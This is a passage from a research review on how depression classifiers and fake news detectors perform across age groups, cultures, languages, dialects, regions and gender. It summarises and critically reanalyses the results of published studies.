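| 26–35 | 1,393 | 0.825 | 17 | 0.984 |
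| 36–45 | 514 | 0.820 | 41 | 0.796 |
| 46–65 | 288 | 0.813 | 289 | 0.782 |
| Over 65 | 23 | 0.733 | 328 | 0.688 |

AUC fell from 0.828 on the general collection to 0.761 on the senior one, which Rutowski and colleagues call excellent portability. The results by age are less reassuring. AUC for speakers aged 46 to 65 was only 0.03 lower in the senior collection than in the general one, so the change of collection had little effect. Within the senior collection, AUC was 0.09 lower for people over 65 than for those aged 46 to 65. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because many of the sessions are repeat visits by the same people.

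The researchers also report that the age gap almost disappears (an AUC of 0.82) for seniors whose questionnaire results stayed on the same side of the depression cut-off in every session. This comparison favours the seniors, because people who cross the cut-off are hard to classify at any age and the researchers removed them only from the senior group.

The study does not establish why older speakers are harder to classify. The speech recognition software may make more mistakes with older voices, or older people may describe their lives differently. The paper quotes one answer from each collection, too few to show a pattern, and both speakers apparently scored as depressed. The younger speaker calls staying at home with two daughters the most stressful thing she has ever done. The older one describes an amazing relationship with a sister and a great home life, with no negative words for a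 classifier to detect.

### Balancing the data by age

Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, asked whether the mix of ages and genders in a dataset affects how well depression classifiers work. They used recordings from a study in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam in which people with major depression said what they were looking forward to in the next seven days. The answers averaged only about 30 words. The researchers passed the transcripts through seven language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and trained a small classifier on each model's output to separate people with many symptoms from people with few.

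They repeated this with data balanced in four ways. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, averaged over the seven models.

| Data balanced by | English | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 62 | 68 | 61 |
| Severity and age | 65 | 51 | 58 |
| Severity and gender | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Severity, age and gender | 58 | 57 | 55 |

Perez-Toro and colleagues' significance tests give little support to their conclusion that age had a more pronounced effect than gender. Balancing by age significantly changed the results for only one of the seven models, MentalBERT, and balancing by gender did not significantly change the results for any. Balancing by both at once significantly changed the results for six.

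The test sets were also tiny, with about 31 recordings each (15% of the 208 used in each experiment). One recording therefore moves a score by about 3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Each of the four age bands has only about eight test recordings. The researchers report that MentalBERT did best on people under 40 and attribute this to its training on Reddit, where users are young. The explanation is reasonable, but the result may be noise.

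In the data balanced only by severity, a classifier could have treated signs of youth as signs of depression. People with severe symptoms were on average six years younger than the others in the English recordings and eight years younger in the Dutch ones. If classifiers had relied on this difference, balancing by age should have lowered the English and Dutch scores most. But the largest fall was in Spanish, where the groups differed by only about a year, and the English average rose.

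Neither study reports results for anyone under 18 or separates people in their late sixties from people in their eighties. Measuring an age gap properly would take texts from every age band, collected with the same questions and the same questionnaire. Measuring a difference in recall to within 6 points would take about 400 depressed people per band. Neither study trained a classifier on older people and tested it on younger ones, which would show whether older people are harder to classify or just differ from the people the classifier was trained on.

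### How distress is expressed in different cultures

Clinical studies have long found that people in different countries describe depression differently. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms of depression, compared with 13% of white Australians. Other studies found that Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms than Canadians of European descent, and that Japanese college women reported more than American college women. Psychiatrists in India also gave priority to pain and poor sleep, while those in the United States focused on thoughts and feelings such as pessimism about the future.

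The most widely accepted explanation is stigma. Where people look down on mental illness, complaining of tiredness or pain is a safer way to ask for help. A classifier that learned to detect sadness and worthlessness could miss these complaints. This is inferred from the clinical findings, and Sakai and colleagues do not measure how often it happens.

Social media research supports the idea that language differs by country. De Choudhury, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Understanding Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expression via Social Media*, compared mental health posts on Twitter by gender and culture, and extended this work in 2017. Their comparison covered India, South Africa, the United States and Britain, using LIWC word categories. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media* (2024) objects that De Choudhury and colleagues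 grouped India with other developing countries, and instead compares Indian users with the rest of the world. Loveys, Torrez and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online*, raised the same concern about the growing number of depression classifiers.

Pendse, Niederhoffer and Sharma (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums*, found that talking to others on an international forum did not change how much clinical language people used, so contact with foreign users may not remove the difference. Developers of a classifier that depends on clinical terms therefore cannot assume that users will adopt them.

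Such differences are difficult to attribute to culture alone. Jin and colleagues found that Weibo and Twitter users differed more by platform than by disorder, even in their posting hours and life events. But the researchers caution that their data cannot separate culture from the platform, the language, the sampling method or the classifiers used to label symptoms.

Sakai and colleagues tested whether large language models reproduce the cultural differences in depression symptoms found in clinical studies. They told each model that it was a person with depression from one of six countries and asked it to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of them bodily. A model that matched the clinical findings would choose bodily symptoms more often as a Japanese, Chinese or Indian person than as an American, Canadian or Australian one. With English prompts, this happened in only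 three of 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of choices. The models tended to choose the same symptoms whatever the country, such as fatigue for GPT-4o and depressed mood for DeepSeek.

Writing the prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations, but the improvement was statistically significant only for DeepSeek, and GPT-4o's answers moved further away. These results measure what the models associate with a nationality, not how well they would recognise a depressed person in Japan. A model that predicted complaints of pain from every Japanese patient would also make errors.

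### English-speaking users in seven countries

Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) test geography most directly, in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*. They searched tweets from 2015 to 2022 for phrases such as "I am depressed", used location tags to identify each user's country, and read the matches to remove jokes and other false disclosures. This left 267 depressed users in seven countries, and they added 264 control users from the same countries. Every user had at least 20 posts in English, and the researchers deleted the disclosure phrases before testing.

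They fine-tuned MentalLongformer, a language model for long texts about mental health, on two older Twitter datasets, CLPsych and one that Shen and colleagues published in 2017. The Shen dataset is different from the Multitask data in which Aguirre and colleagues looked for race and gender gaps. The table shows the recall in each country.

| Country | Depressed users | Trained on CLPsych | Trained on the Shen data |
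|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| United States | 64 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| South Africa | 35 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Philippines | 58 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| India | 19 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Nigeria | 15 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

When trained on CLPsych, the classifier found 45% of the depressed users in the Global North (the first three countries) and 17% of those in the Global South. It flagged few control users in either region, so its higher recall in the North did not come from indiscriminate flagging and is good evidence of a performance gap.

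The second classifier flagged Northern users much more often than Southern users, but was no better at distinguishing depressed users from controls in the North. It identified 90% of depressed users in the North and 48% in the South, but its F1 in the North was only 0.68, about what flagging everyone would score. Assuming each region had as many controls as depressed users, the published recall and F1 imply that it flagged about three-quarters of controls in the North and a quarter in the South. Its balanced accuracy was then about 0.58 in the North and 0.62 in the South.

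The false alarms may come from the training data. The Shen data appear to be the Tsinghua collection, whose control tweets all date from December 2016. A classifier that has learned to associate that month with good mental health would classify few people as healthy based on tweets from other years.

Ali and colleagues write that all the models struggled with users from Nigeria and India, but the second classifier had an F1 of 0.70 in India and 0.64 in the United States. It missed more people in the Philippines than anywhere else. With 19 depressed users in India and 15 in Nigeria, one person changes recall by 5 to 7 points, so the ranking of individual countries means little. (The paper also tested logistic regression, but its regional and country results for CLPsych conflict. The regional table gives a recall of 0.17 for the South, while the country figures imply about 0.33.)

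The real gap could be larger than the gap measured in these tests, because the search for English phrases excluded people who describe depression using different words. The search for self-disclosed diagnoses in older datasets had the same limitation.

To look for causes of the errors, Ali and colleagues compared the most frequent words. "God", "life" and "love" were common among users in the Global South, especially Nigeria and India, while "work", "day" and "time" were common in the North. A classifier trained mostly on Northern users may have learned little about what religious language means in a post about distress, but the researchers did not test whether these words caused the errors.

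### A sentence that an English word list misses

Some users in Nigeria, India and the Philippines also mixed English with other languages. One misclassified Filipino user wrote in English of being worthless and feeling dead inside, then continued in Tagalog: "gusto ko magbakasyon ng mahabang mahaba". This literally means "I want to take a very long vacation", but after the English words it reads more like a wish to get away from everything.

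The classifier that Ali and colleagues examined for errors was a logistic regression with weights for 7,000 terms from English tweets. Suppose, with invented weights, that the user's English words add up to a total of 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 55%. The result then depends on what happens to the Tagalog sentence:

| Treatment of the sentence | Change to the total | Probability of depression |
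|---|---|---|
| Left in Tagalog | 0 | 55% |
| Translated word for word | −0.5 | 43% |
| Understood as a sign of distress | +0.6 | 69% |

If the sentence is left in Tagalog, it has no effect, because its words are not among the 7,000 terms. If most of a user's saddest sentences are in Tagalog, the classifier can use only the user's other sentences. Translating the sentence makes the result worse here, because the English word "vacation" usually appears in cheerful posts and would probably have a negative weight, like "fun" and "wedding" in the Reddit study by Sherman and colleagues. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier no longer flags the user.

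An English word list such as LIWC fails in the same way, because it either finds no match or counts the vacation as leisure. A large language model that handles both languages might understand the sentence, but it would also have to infer what the vacation stands for.

Ali and colleagues presented the post as an example of mixed language but did not rerun the classifier without the Tagalog, so it is unknown how much the mixing contributed to this error. Few datasets would let developers test this. Puspo and colleagues counted three mixed-language datasets among the 45 from outside social media, and one of those seems to contain only Chilean Spanish.

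### Scores by language

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* compares seven language models on eight datasets in six languages. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models when prompted without examples, next to the best score that earlier researchers reported for a model trained on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Earlier trained model | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
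| Arabic, depression | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Arabic, suicidal thoughts | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Bengali, depression | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese, suicidal thoughts | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Russian, depression | none | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Spanish, suicidal thoughts | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Thai, depression | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Thai, suicidal thoughts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

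The choice of model mattered much more than the language. GPT-4o averaged 0.80, while Ministral, a small model that anyone can download, averaged 0.36. Fine-tuning Ministral on each dataset raised its average to about 0.58. A clinic that has to run a small model on its own computers, for privacy or cost, could therefore get far worse results than one using a leading commercial model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

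The scores cannot be used to rank the languages. GPT-4o and Claude scored lowest on Spanish, although it has far more digital text than Bengali, probably because the Spanish dataset is small (1,068 posts) or its labels are unreliable. GPT-4o's scores differ by 6 points even between the two Thai datasets. None of the eight datasets is in English, so the study cannot measure how much worse the models do outside English.

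To find out how much translation loses, the researchers machine-translated every dataset into English and back, then repeated the tests. They report that the losses varied by language and were greater for Spanish and Arabic, but their own figures contradict this. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude's by exactly 0.06. Losses would normally vary between datasets, especially as the back-translated Spanish posts barely resembled the originals, so these figures are doubtful evidence about translation. The Bengali results also look wrong, because all seven models have identical scores with examples and with step-by-step reasoning.

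Perez-Toro and colleagues used recordings that allow a fairer comparison, since all the speakers answered the same question and filled in the same questionnaire. They report that English generally did best, followed by Spanish and Dutch. But averaged over the models, English led in two of the four versions of the data, and Spanish and Dutch in one each.

Better evidence of a language gap comes from a related condition. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) describes a language model that used interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia to estimate their scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which clinicians use to rate symptoms. The interviews were in several languages, but the prompt was always in English. On average, the model's total was 1.3 points below the clinicians' for English interviews, 4.8 for Spanish and 6.9 for Korean.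 The standard errors were 0.4, 1.3 and 1.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The model underestimated symptoms including anxiety in both Spanish and Korean speakers, depression in Spanish speakers, and guilt in Korean speakers. A clinic that used the model to refer everyone above a fixed score would therefore miss more Spanish and Korean speakers than English speakers with the same symptoms. But the interviews came from different countries, where clinicians may rate the same symptoms differently, so language may not be the whole cause.

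Changing only the language avoids that problem. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that when models were given the same description of depression in English rather than Chinese, they judged it more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same difference in people, so the models may be reproducing a human attitude. Because the description came with no diagnosis, it is unclear whether the English answers overstated the severity or the Chinese answers understated it.

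## Fake news detection across regions, languages and dialects

Fake news classifiers usually do worse in regions and languages that their training data did not cover. In one test, a classifier trained on largely American articles caught just under half of the fake items in an Indian collection. Large language models have also judged claims from Africa less accurately than claims from North America.

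A classifier might label a false Swahili post about a clinic in Nairobi as true for any of three reasons. It may handle Swahili badly. It may handle Swahili well but have no information about the clinic. Or it may have learned the typical features of American fake news, which Kenyan fake news does not share.

Researchers can test the effect of language by giving a classifier the same claims in several languages, and the effect of local knowledge by comparing claims from several regions in a single language. Local patterns of falsehood are harder to isolate because datasets from different regions usually differ in other ways.

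### Western names in Indian news

Mandava, Deepak P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, propose that news from the Global South is more likely to be true when it is about the Global North, for instance when an Indian site reports on an American election. They attribute this to how news earns money. All online news earns money from attention, and foreign stories can attract plenty of it. Fake news can also earn money from people who want to change opinions, such as a company that wants a rival's film to fail. Few people would pay Chinese media to smear an American candidate, so paid falsehoods tend to be about local matters.

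To look for this pattern, the researchers compared four similarly sized sets of articles. Real and fake articles from ISOT, the dataset whose real news all comes from Reuters, represented the Global North. Real and fake articles from Indian collections represented the Global South. The table shows the share of articles in each set that mention a given word.

| Word | ISOT, real | ISOT, fake | Indian, real | Indian, fake |
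|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.8% | 17.7% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Trump | 44.8% | 53.3% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Clinton | 10.2% | 21.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Britain | 7.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Washington | 18.2% | not given | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Europe | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

In the Indian data, words such as "Trump" and "United States" are each about two to five times as common in real items as in fake ones. If half of the items are real, an Indian item that mentions "United States" is real about 80% of the time. "Trump" is a sign of real news in the Indian data but a weak sign of fake news in ISOT. A classifier that learned the Indian pattern would therefore rely on a shortcut that fails on American news, where about half of the articles mention Trump.

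Mandava and colleagues then trained FNDNet, a neural network for fake news detection, on each region's data and tested it on the other's.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fake, caught | Fake, missed | Real, wrongly flagged | Real, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Indian data | 455 | 482 | 285 | 605 |
| Indian data | ISOT | 90 | 847 | 6 | 884 |

The network trained on ISOT had a recall of 49% on the Indian items and a false positive rate of 32%, so a flag was weak evidence that an item was fake. The researchers had expected a poor result because the Western words that help the network classify ISOT articles are rare in Indian news. The network trained on Indian data labelled 95% of the ISOT articles real, catching only 10% of the fake ones and wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of the real ones. The researchers had predicted this too, because ISOT is full of the Western names that are associated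 with real news in India.

The results fit the explanation but do not establish it. Mandava and colleagues tested only one kind of network, and they do not report how well it did on data from its own region, so it is unclear how much changing region affected its performance. ISOT is also a poor basis for such a test, because Kishi and colleagues had already found that a classifier trained on it failed on other English datasets.

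The Indian data may have a similar flaw. They come from two news collections on Kaggle and from FakeNewsIndia, a collection of fake news incidents. The fake items seem likely to come mainly from FakeNewsIndia and the real ones from Kaggle, in which case the two groups differ in more than their truth. Indian fact-checkers probably concentrate on rumours about India, while established newspapers also publish foreign news. The fake items may also be shorter, and a shorter text is less likely to contain any given word, Western or not. A network that had learned to treat long articles as real would label nearly all of ISOT real, whatever names the articles contained.

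In ISOT, "United States", "Britain", "Europe" and "Japan" are all more common in real articles than in fake ones. For "Britain" and "Japan" the ratio is about seven to one, larger than any ratio in the Indian data. Foreign place names may therefore be a sign of professional reporting in general, not only of truthful news from the Global South.

Deleting the Western names from the Indian articles and retraining the network would show how much the names matter. If the retrained network still labelled nearly all ISOT articles as real, the names could not be the main cause.

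### Languages with little data

Results from separate studies cannot show which languages classifiers handle badly, because each study uses its own dataset. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98.71% for a model that detects fake news in Bangla and an F1 of 0.62 for one applied to political tweets mixing Swahili and English. The difference may be due as much to the tweets as to the language.

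BLUFF, the 78-language dataset, lets researchers compare 58 low-resource languages with 20 high-resource ones. Lucas and colleagues fine-tuned ten language models to distinguish real from fake items, first on English only and then on all the languages together. The table shows macro-F1 (in percent) for five of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | English training, high-resource | English training, low-resource | Joint training, high-resource | Joint training, low-resource |
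|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 96.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| mDeBERTa | 96.1 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 90.4 |
| mBERT | 86.5 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| XLM-V | 80.2 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 64.1 |
| XLM-100 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Average of ten | 81.9 | 72.0 | 84.7 | 81.0 |

Models trained on English scored an average of 9.9 points lower in low-resource languages, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for LaBSE to 18.5 for XLM-V. Joint training reduced the average gap to 3.7 points. The paper's summary reports a larger drop of up to 25.3%, which comes from the worst model, XLM-100, on a harder task with eight classes that also depended on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Its score fell from 53.5 to 28.2.

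Part of the gap comes from the writing system. Averaged over the models, scores were 68.8 when the training and test languages shared a script and 52.4 when they did not. Models trained on languages in the Latin alphabet scored 77 on languages in Cyrillic but only 47 on those in Arabic script. Scores on Arabic script were only about 40 even when the training languages also used it, so unfamiliar letters cannot be the whole explanation.

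These scores overstate how well the models would work on other datasets. Lucas and colleagues also tested the BLUFF-trained models on 36,612 items in 53 languages from 28 outside sources. LaBSE's score fell from about 97 to 46 in high-resource languages and 50 in low-resource ones. The best model, mDeBERTa, scored 65 and 60. Changing the dataset therefore lowered LaBSE's score by about 50 points, whereas moving from high-resource to low-resource languages within BLUFF had lowered it by at most two.

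BLUFF also cannot separate the effects of language from those of content, because fact-checkers in different countries check different claims. Its human-written items come mostly from Europe and South Asia, so it provides little evidence about African or indigenous languages.

The tests also covered seven large language models of up to 8 billion parameters, prompted without training examples. With English prompts, three of them did better in low-resource languages. But none scored above 66 in either group of languages, so the small gaps between the groups mostly reflect poor results in both.

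Classifiers that pick out claims worth checking can be less accurate in some languages than in others. *MultiCW* (2026), a test of such classifiers, reports that fine-tuned models were 96–98% accurate in Portuguese, French and German but only 80–81% accurate in Arabic. The large language models in the test did badly in Arabic and Bulgarian.

### The same claims in eight languages

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues isolated the effect of language better in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) by giving eight large language models the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims, half of them true, mixed fact-checked news with encyclopedic facts. The models were open-weight and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters.

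Every model did best in English. The average AUC was 0.046 lower in the other languages. The gap was larger for the two smallest models, at 0.116 and 0.130. Llama-3B had an AUC of 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. The models misclassified 15.7% of the claims they had classified correctly in English when given them in another language.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the facts in those languages or encoded them without using them in their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict whether a claim was true from the model's internal activations as it processed the claim. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe had an AUC of 0.871, far above the 0.523 for the model's own answers. Averaged over the models and the non-English languages, the AUC was 0.910 for the probe and 0.823 for the models' answers.

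By comparing the probe with the answers in each language, the researchers estimated that 0.026 of the average gap came from information missing inside the models and the other 0.021 from a failure to turn available information into a correct answer. To check this, they shifted and rotated each language's internal representations to line up with the English ones. Although this cannot add information, it raised Llama-3B's AUC in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841.

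The study is the best evidence here that language alone can change a model's verdict. However, the researchers took the translations from an existing collection, so a mistranslated claim would count as a model's error. The study also covers only languages that are widely used online, and the gap could be larger for others, such as Hausa or Khmer.

### Dialects of English

The same question applies to dialects within one language. In 2021, *Across the Pond and Back* set out to test detectors of deceptive news on both natural and artificial regional dialects. It argued that ordinary test sets are unlikely to represent the regional variation in the text a detector is used on, and that a single performance score does not show where the detector fails.

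In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. They took nine existing datasets, including LIAR, and used software to rewrite the items in 50 varieties of English, such as Jamaican, Indian and Appalachian. The software applies grammatical rules from a linguistic atlas. For example, it might change "will join forces" to "finna join forces", or "we need to do this" to "we are needing to do this". After quality checks, 195,000 items remained. Like a gender swap, the rewriting should leave the truth of an item unchanged, so any change in the classifier's verdict comes from the wording.

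Most classifiers trained on standard American English lost only 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 on the rewritten versions of human-written items, and BERT still scored 96.6. Items written by AI caused almost no loss. Some classifiers had more trouble when the data mixed human and AI text. RoBERTa scored 87.3 and XLM-R 83.3, though BERT scored 97.2.

The paper's figures do not support its claim that training on many languages explains the good results. When the researchers trained models on one dialect and tested them on the others, the multilingual XLM-R did worst, with an average F1 of 39.8, while mDeBERTa, also multilingual, averaged 97.2. BERT, which was trained mainly on English, beat the multilingual mBERT on mixed data.

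A small average loss in performance can still hurt speakers of a dialect, and the kind of harm depends on the training data. After training on standard English alone, the classifiers missed more false human-written items in 33 of the 50 dialects, by 1.4 points on average. After training on dialect text, they wrongly flagged more true items in 43 dialects, by 4.7 points. Overall, rewriting items in dialect caused 6.5 wrong flags for every miss. The classifiers were more than 95% confident in about four-fifths of these wrong flags, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would miss most of them.

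Large language models did much worse without training. Mistral-7B had the highest F1, 78.3, but this figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that the model missed 99.3% of the false dialect items, and the two results are incompatible. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2, 20 points below its score on standard English. The models often declined to answer, which explains some of the lowest scores.

The researchers call their results a lower bound, because real dialects also differ in vocabulary and style. That is plausible, but the software can also produce sentences that no speaker would write, and errors on those would exaggerate the problem. The researchers know of no dataset of false news that people wrote in a non-standard dialect, so nobody can check the claim yet. A dialect speaker in Lagos also writes about Lagos, so real posts would combine the effects of dialect and local knowledge.

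### Claims from six regions

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, come closest to isolating the role of local knowledge. They collected 100 statements from each of six regions, half true and half false, apparently all in English. The false statements came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, and the true ones from leading news outlets in each region. Three large language models rated each statement true, false or unclear, and the researchers counted "unclear" as an error.

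Each model judged the statements in three ways: from the statement alone, with tools for looking up Wikipedia pages, and with the text of the source article. The table shows percent accuracy for the first two.

| Region | GPT-4o, alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone | Llama 3.3, alone | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | Llama 3.3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 66 | 67 | 19 | 24 | 58 |
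| Middle East | 63 | 85 | 76 | 26 | 38 | 76 |
| Latin America | 60 | 82 | 83 | 25 | 40 | 82 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 87 | 84 | 42 | 46 | 85 |
| Europe | 76 | 92 | 87 | 33 | 69 | 87 |
| North America | 75 | 97 | 96 | 52 | 74 | 93 |

Africa had the lowest accuracy in every column. When given only the statement, the models were 14 to 19 points less accurate on the Global South (Africa, the Middle East and Latin America) than on the other three regions. With only 100 statements per region, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the 29-to-32-point gap between Africa and North America is too large to be chance.

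When the models were given the source article, their accuracy was between 97% and 100% in every region. This shows that they could compare a claim with the article, but for false statements the article was AFP's fact-check, which contains the answer. A real system must first find such an article, and one may not exist for a rumour in a small town.

With Wikipedia, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 65% to 33% and Claude's from 85% to 49%, while Llama's fell by only two points. Most of the drop came from "unclear" verdicts rather than wrong ones.

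| Model | "Unclear", alone | "Unclear", Wikipedia | Correct when it gave a verdict, alone | Correct when it gave a verdict, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 184 of 600 | 396 of 600 | 94% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 600 | 285 of 600 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7 of 600 | 24 of 600 | 83% | 84% |

Wikipedia even reduced the most harmful kind of error, calling a false statement true. These errors fell from 21 to 4 for GPT-4o, from 36 to 17 for Claude and from 89 to 69 for Llama. (The paper describes this as fewer true statements called false, but its counts show the reverse.) A fact-checker who uses the model as a first filter might prefer the cautious version, but an answer of "unclear" gives little help to a reader with no one else to ask.

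Access to Wikipedia did not reduce the regional gap. The gap between the Global North and the Global South rose from 14 to 29 points for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama, and stayed at 19 for GPT-4o. The researchers do not report "unclear" verdicts by region, so Claude may have made more mistakes on African claims or found less information about them. When given only the statement, Llama almost never answered "unclear", so at least 26 of its 33 failures on African statements were wrong verdicts.

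Coelho and colleagues chose statements that predate the models' training cutoff. The training data may therefore include the fact-check of an American claim many times and that of a Cameroonian claim not at all. In that case the gap between regions reflects how much the models memorized about each one, and it could be different for claims made after the cutoff.

Searching beyond Wikipedia may not be enough. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles based on false claims about different countries. Checking the claims against retrieved evidence reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions, which they attribute to unequal access to good sources.

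The language of the evidence also matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), two small open models often gave the wrong verdict even when they received the correct evidence for each claim.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |

Almost all the claims in this test were false, so accuracy mainly measures how often a model rejected a claim. A program that rejected everything would have scored close to 100%. Llama scored 18% in Romanian, which means it rarely rejected a claim even when given the refutation. The near-perfect scores that Coelho and colleagues found when models were given the right article may therefore not hold for small models outside English.

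### Claims in 30 languages

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) used far more data but did not separate the three causes. It gathered 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and 2024, and asked five models to label each one true or false, or to give no verdict. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims but still reached 73% accuracy, so the accuracy figures must leave out the claims without a verdict. The last column below counts those claims as failures.

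| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% |

The researchers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic ones and 41.9% of Polish ones, but on only 17.1% of German and 12.5% of Dutch ones. The amount of digital text in a language does not explain this order, since Arabic is a high-resource language and Dutch is not under the definition that Wang and colleagues use.

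The mix of true and false claims could account for much of the difference in accuracy between languages. Suppose a model recognises 90% of false claims but only 40% of true ones in every language. It will be right 87.5% of the time in a language where 95% of the checked claims are false, but only 65% of the time in one where half are false, although it handles both equally well. Comparing recall and false positive rates for each language would remove this effect.

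Error rates also vary with topic and wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of those expressed as opinions. It was wrong on 67.6% of older Serbian claims that stated facts about the economy or the environment, but on 5.2% of newer German opinions about health. If Serbian fact-checkers mostly check economic figures and German ones mostly check health rumours, topic explains some of the apparent difference between the languages.

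GPT-4o was right on 80% of claims that appeared after its training data ended and 73% of earlier ones, although a lack of knowledge should hurt most on the later claims. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on how a claim sounds. A model that does this would make systematic errors in places where false claims have a different style, but the study did not test for that.

### Stronger models

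The fact-checking studies above tested models from 2024 and 2025 or small open ones, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of 2026 perform. The language gap has shrunk for some tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English and found no significant overall difference between the languages. However, engineering does not vary by country, so this test does not measure local knowledge.

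Models have had more trouble with everyday knowledge in smaller languages. *Global PIQA* (2025) includes about 100 common-sense questions, written to depend as little as possible on culture and translated into 131 language varieties. Even the best commercial model was 68 percentage points less accurate on these questions in its worst language than in its best. The best open model averaged over 25 points lower in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than in those of Europe or East Asia. A model with such gaps would probably misread some of the claims it was meant to check.

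By contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tested four open models on national statistics, such as patent counts, and found that they invented more figures for the Global North than for the Global South. But many countries in the Global South have small totals, and the scoring accepted less precise answers for small numbers. The models may therefore have appeared more accurate on the Global South only because of the scoring.

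## Gender in fake news detection

Most claims are equally true whoever makes them, so gender should rarely affect a fake news classifier's verdict. Fake news datasets contain more texts about men than about women, and classifiers trained on such data have done better on texts about men. Large language models sometimes change their verdict on a statement when its speaker changes from a congressman to a congresswoman, though random variation may explain many of those changes. The consistent differences between men and women are at most about 2 percentage points, far smaller than the regional gaps in fact-checking, and some models favour men while others favour women.

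### How gender enters the data

*Gender Bias in Fake News* (2022) analysed public benchmark datasets and found that gender bias was more prevalent in fake news, including in how often each gender appears. *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports a "stark" gender skew, on average, across the datasets it examined, along with a geographical one. The problem probably starts in journalism, since a 2021 study cited by Chalehchaleh and colleagues found that women were under-represented and stereotyped in ordinary news abstracts.

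If one gender appears more often in fake news than in real news, a classifier can use words such as "she" as a shortcut to the label. Even if each gender's share were the same in both, a classifier that sees fewer stories about women than about men has less chance to learn what true and false stories about women look like. The words around "she" could also differ between real and fake news, and a classifier could learn those combinations.

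Job titles in LIAR are a more direct cue. Chalehchaleh and colleagues found 9,223 statements that listed the speaker's job or affiliation. Of these, 507 had a male title such as "Councilman", 114 had a female one such as "Chairwoman", and 8,111 had a neutral one such as "Attorney". The rest were attributed to groups or to sources such as social media posts. In their final dataset, 57.3% of the statements with female titles were false, compared with 43.8% of those with male titles.

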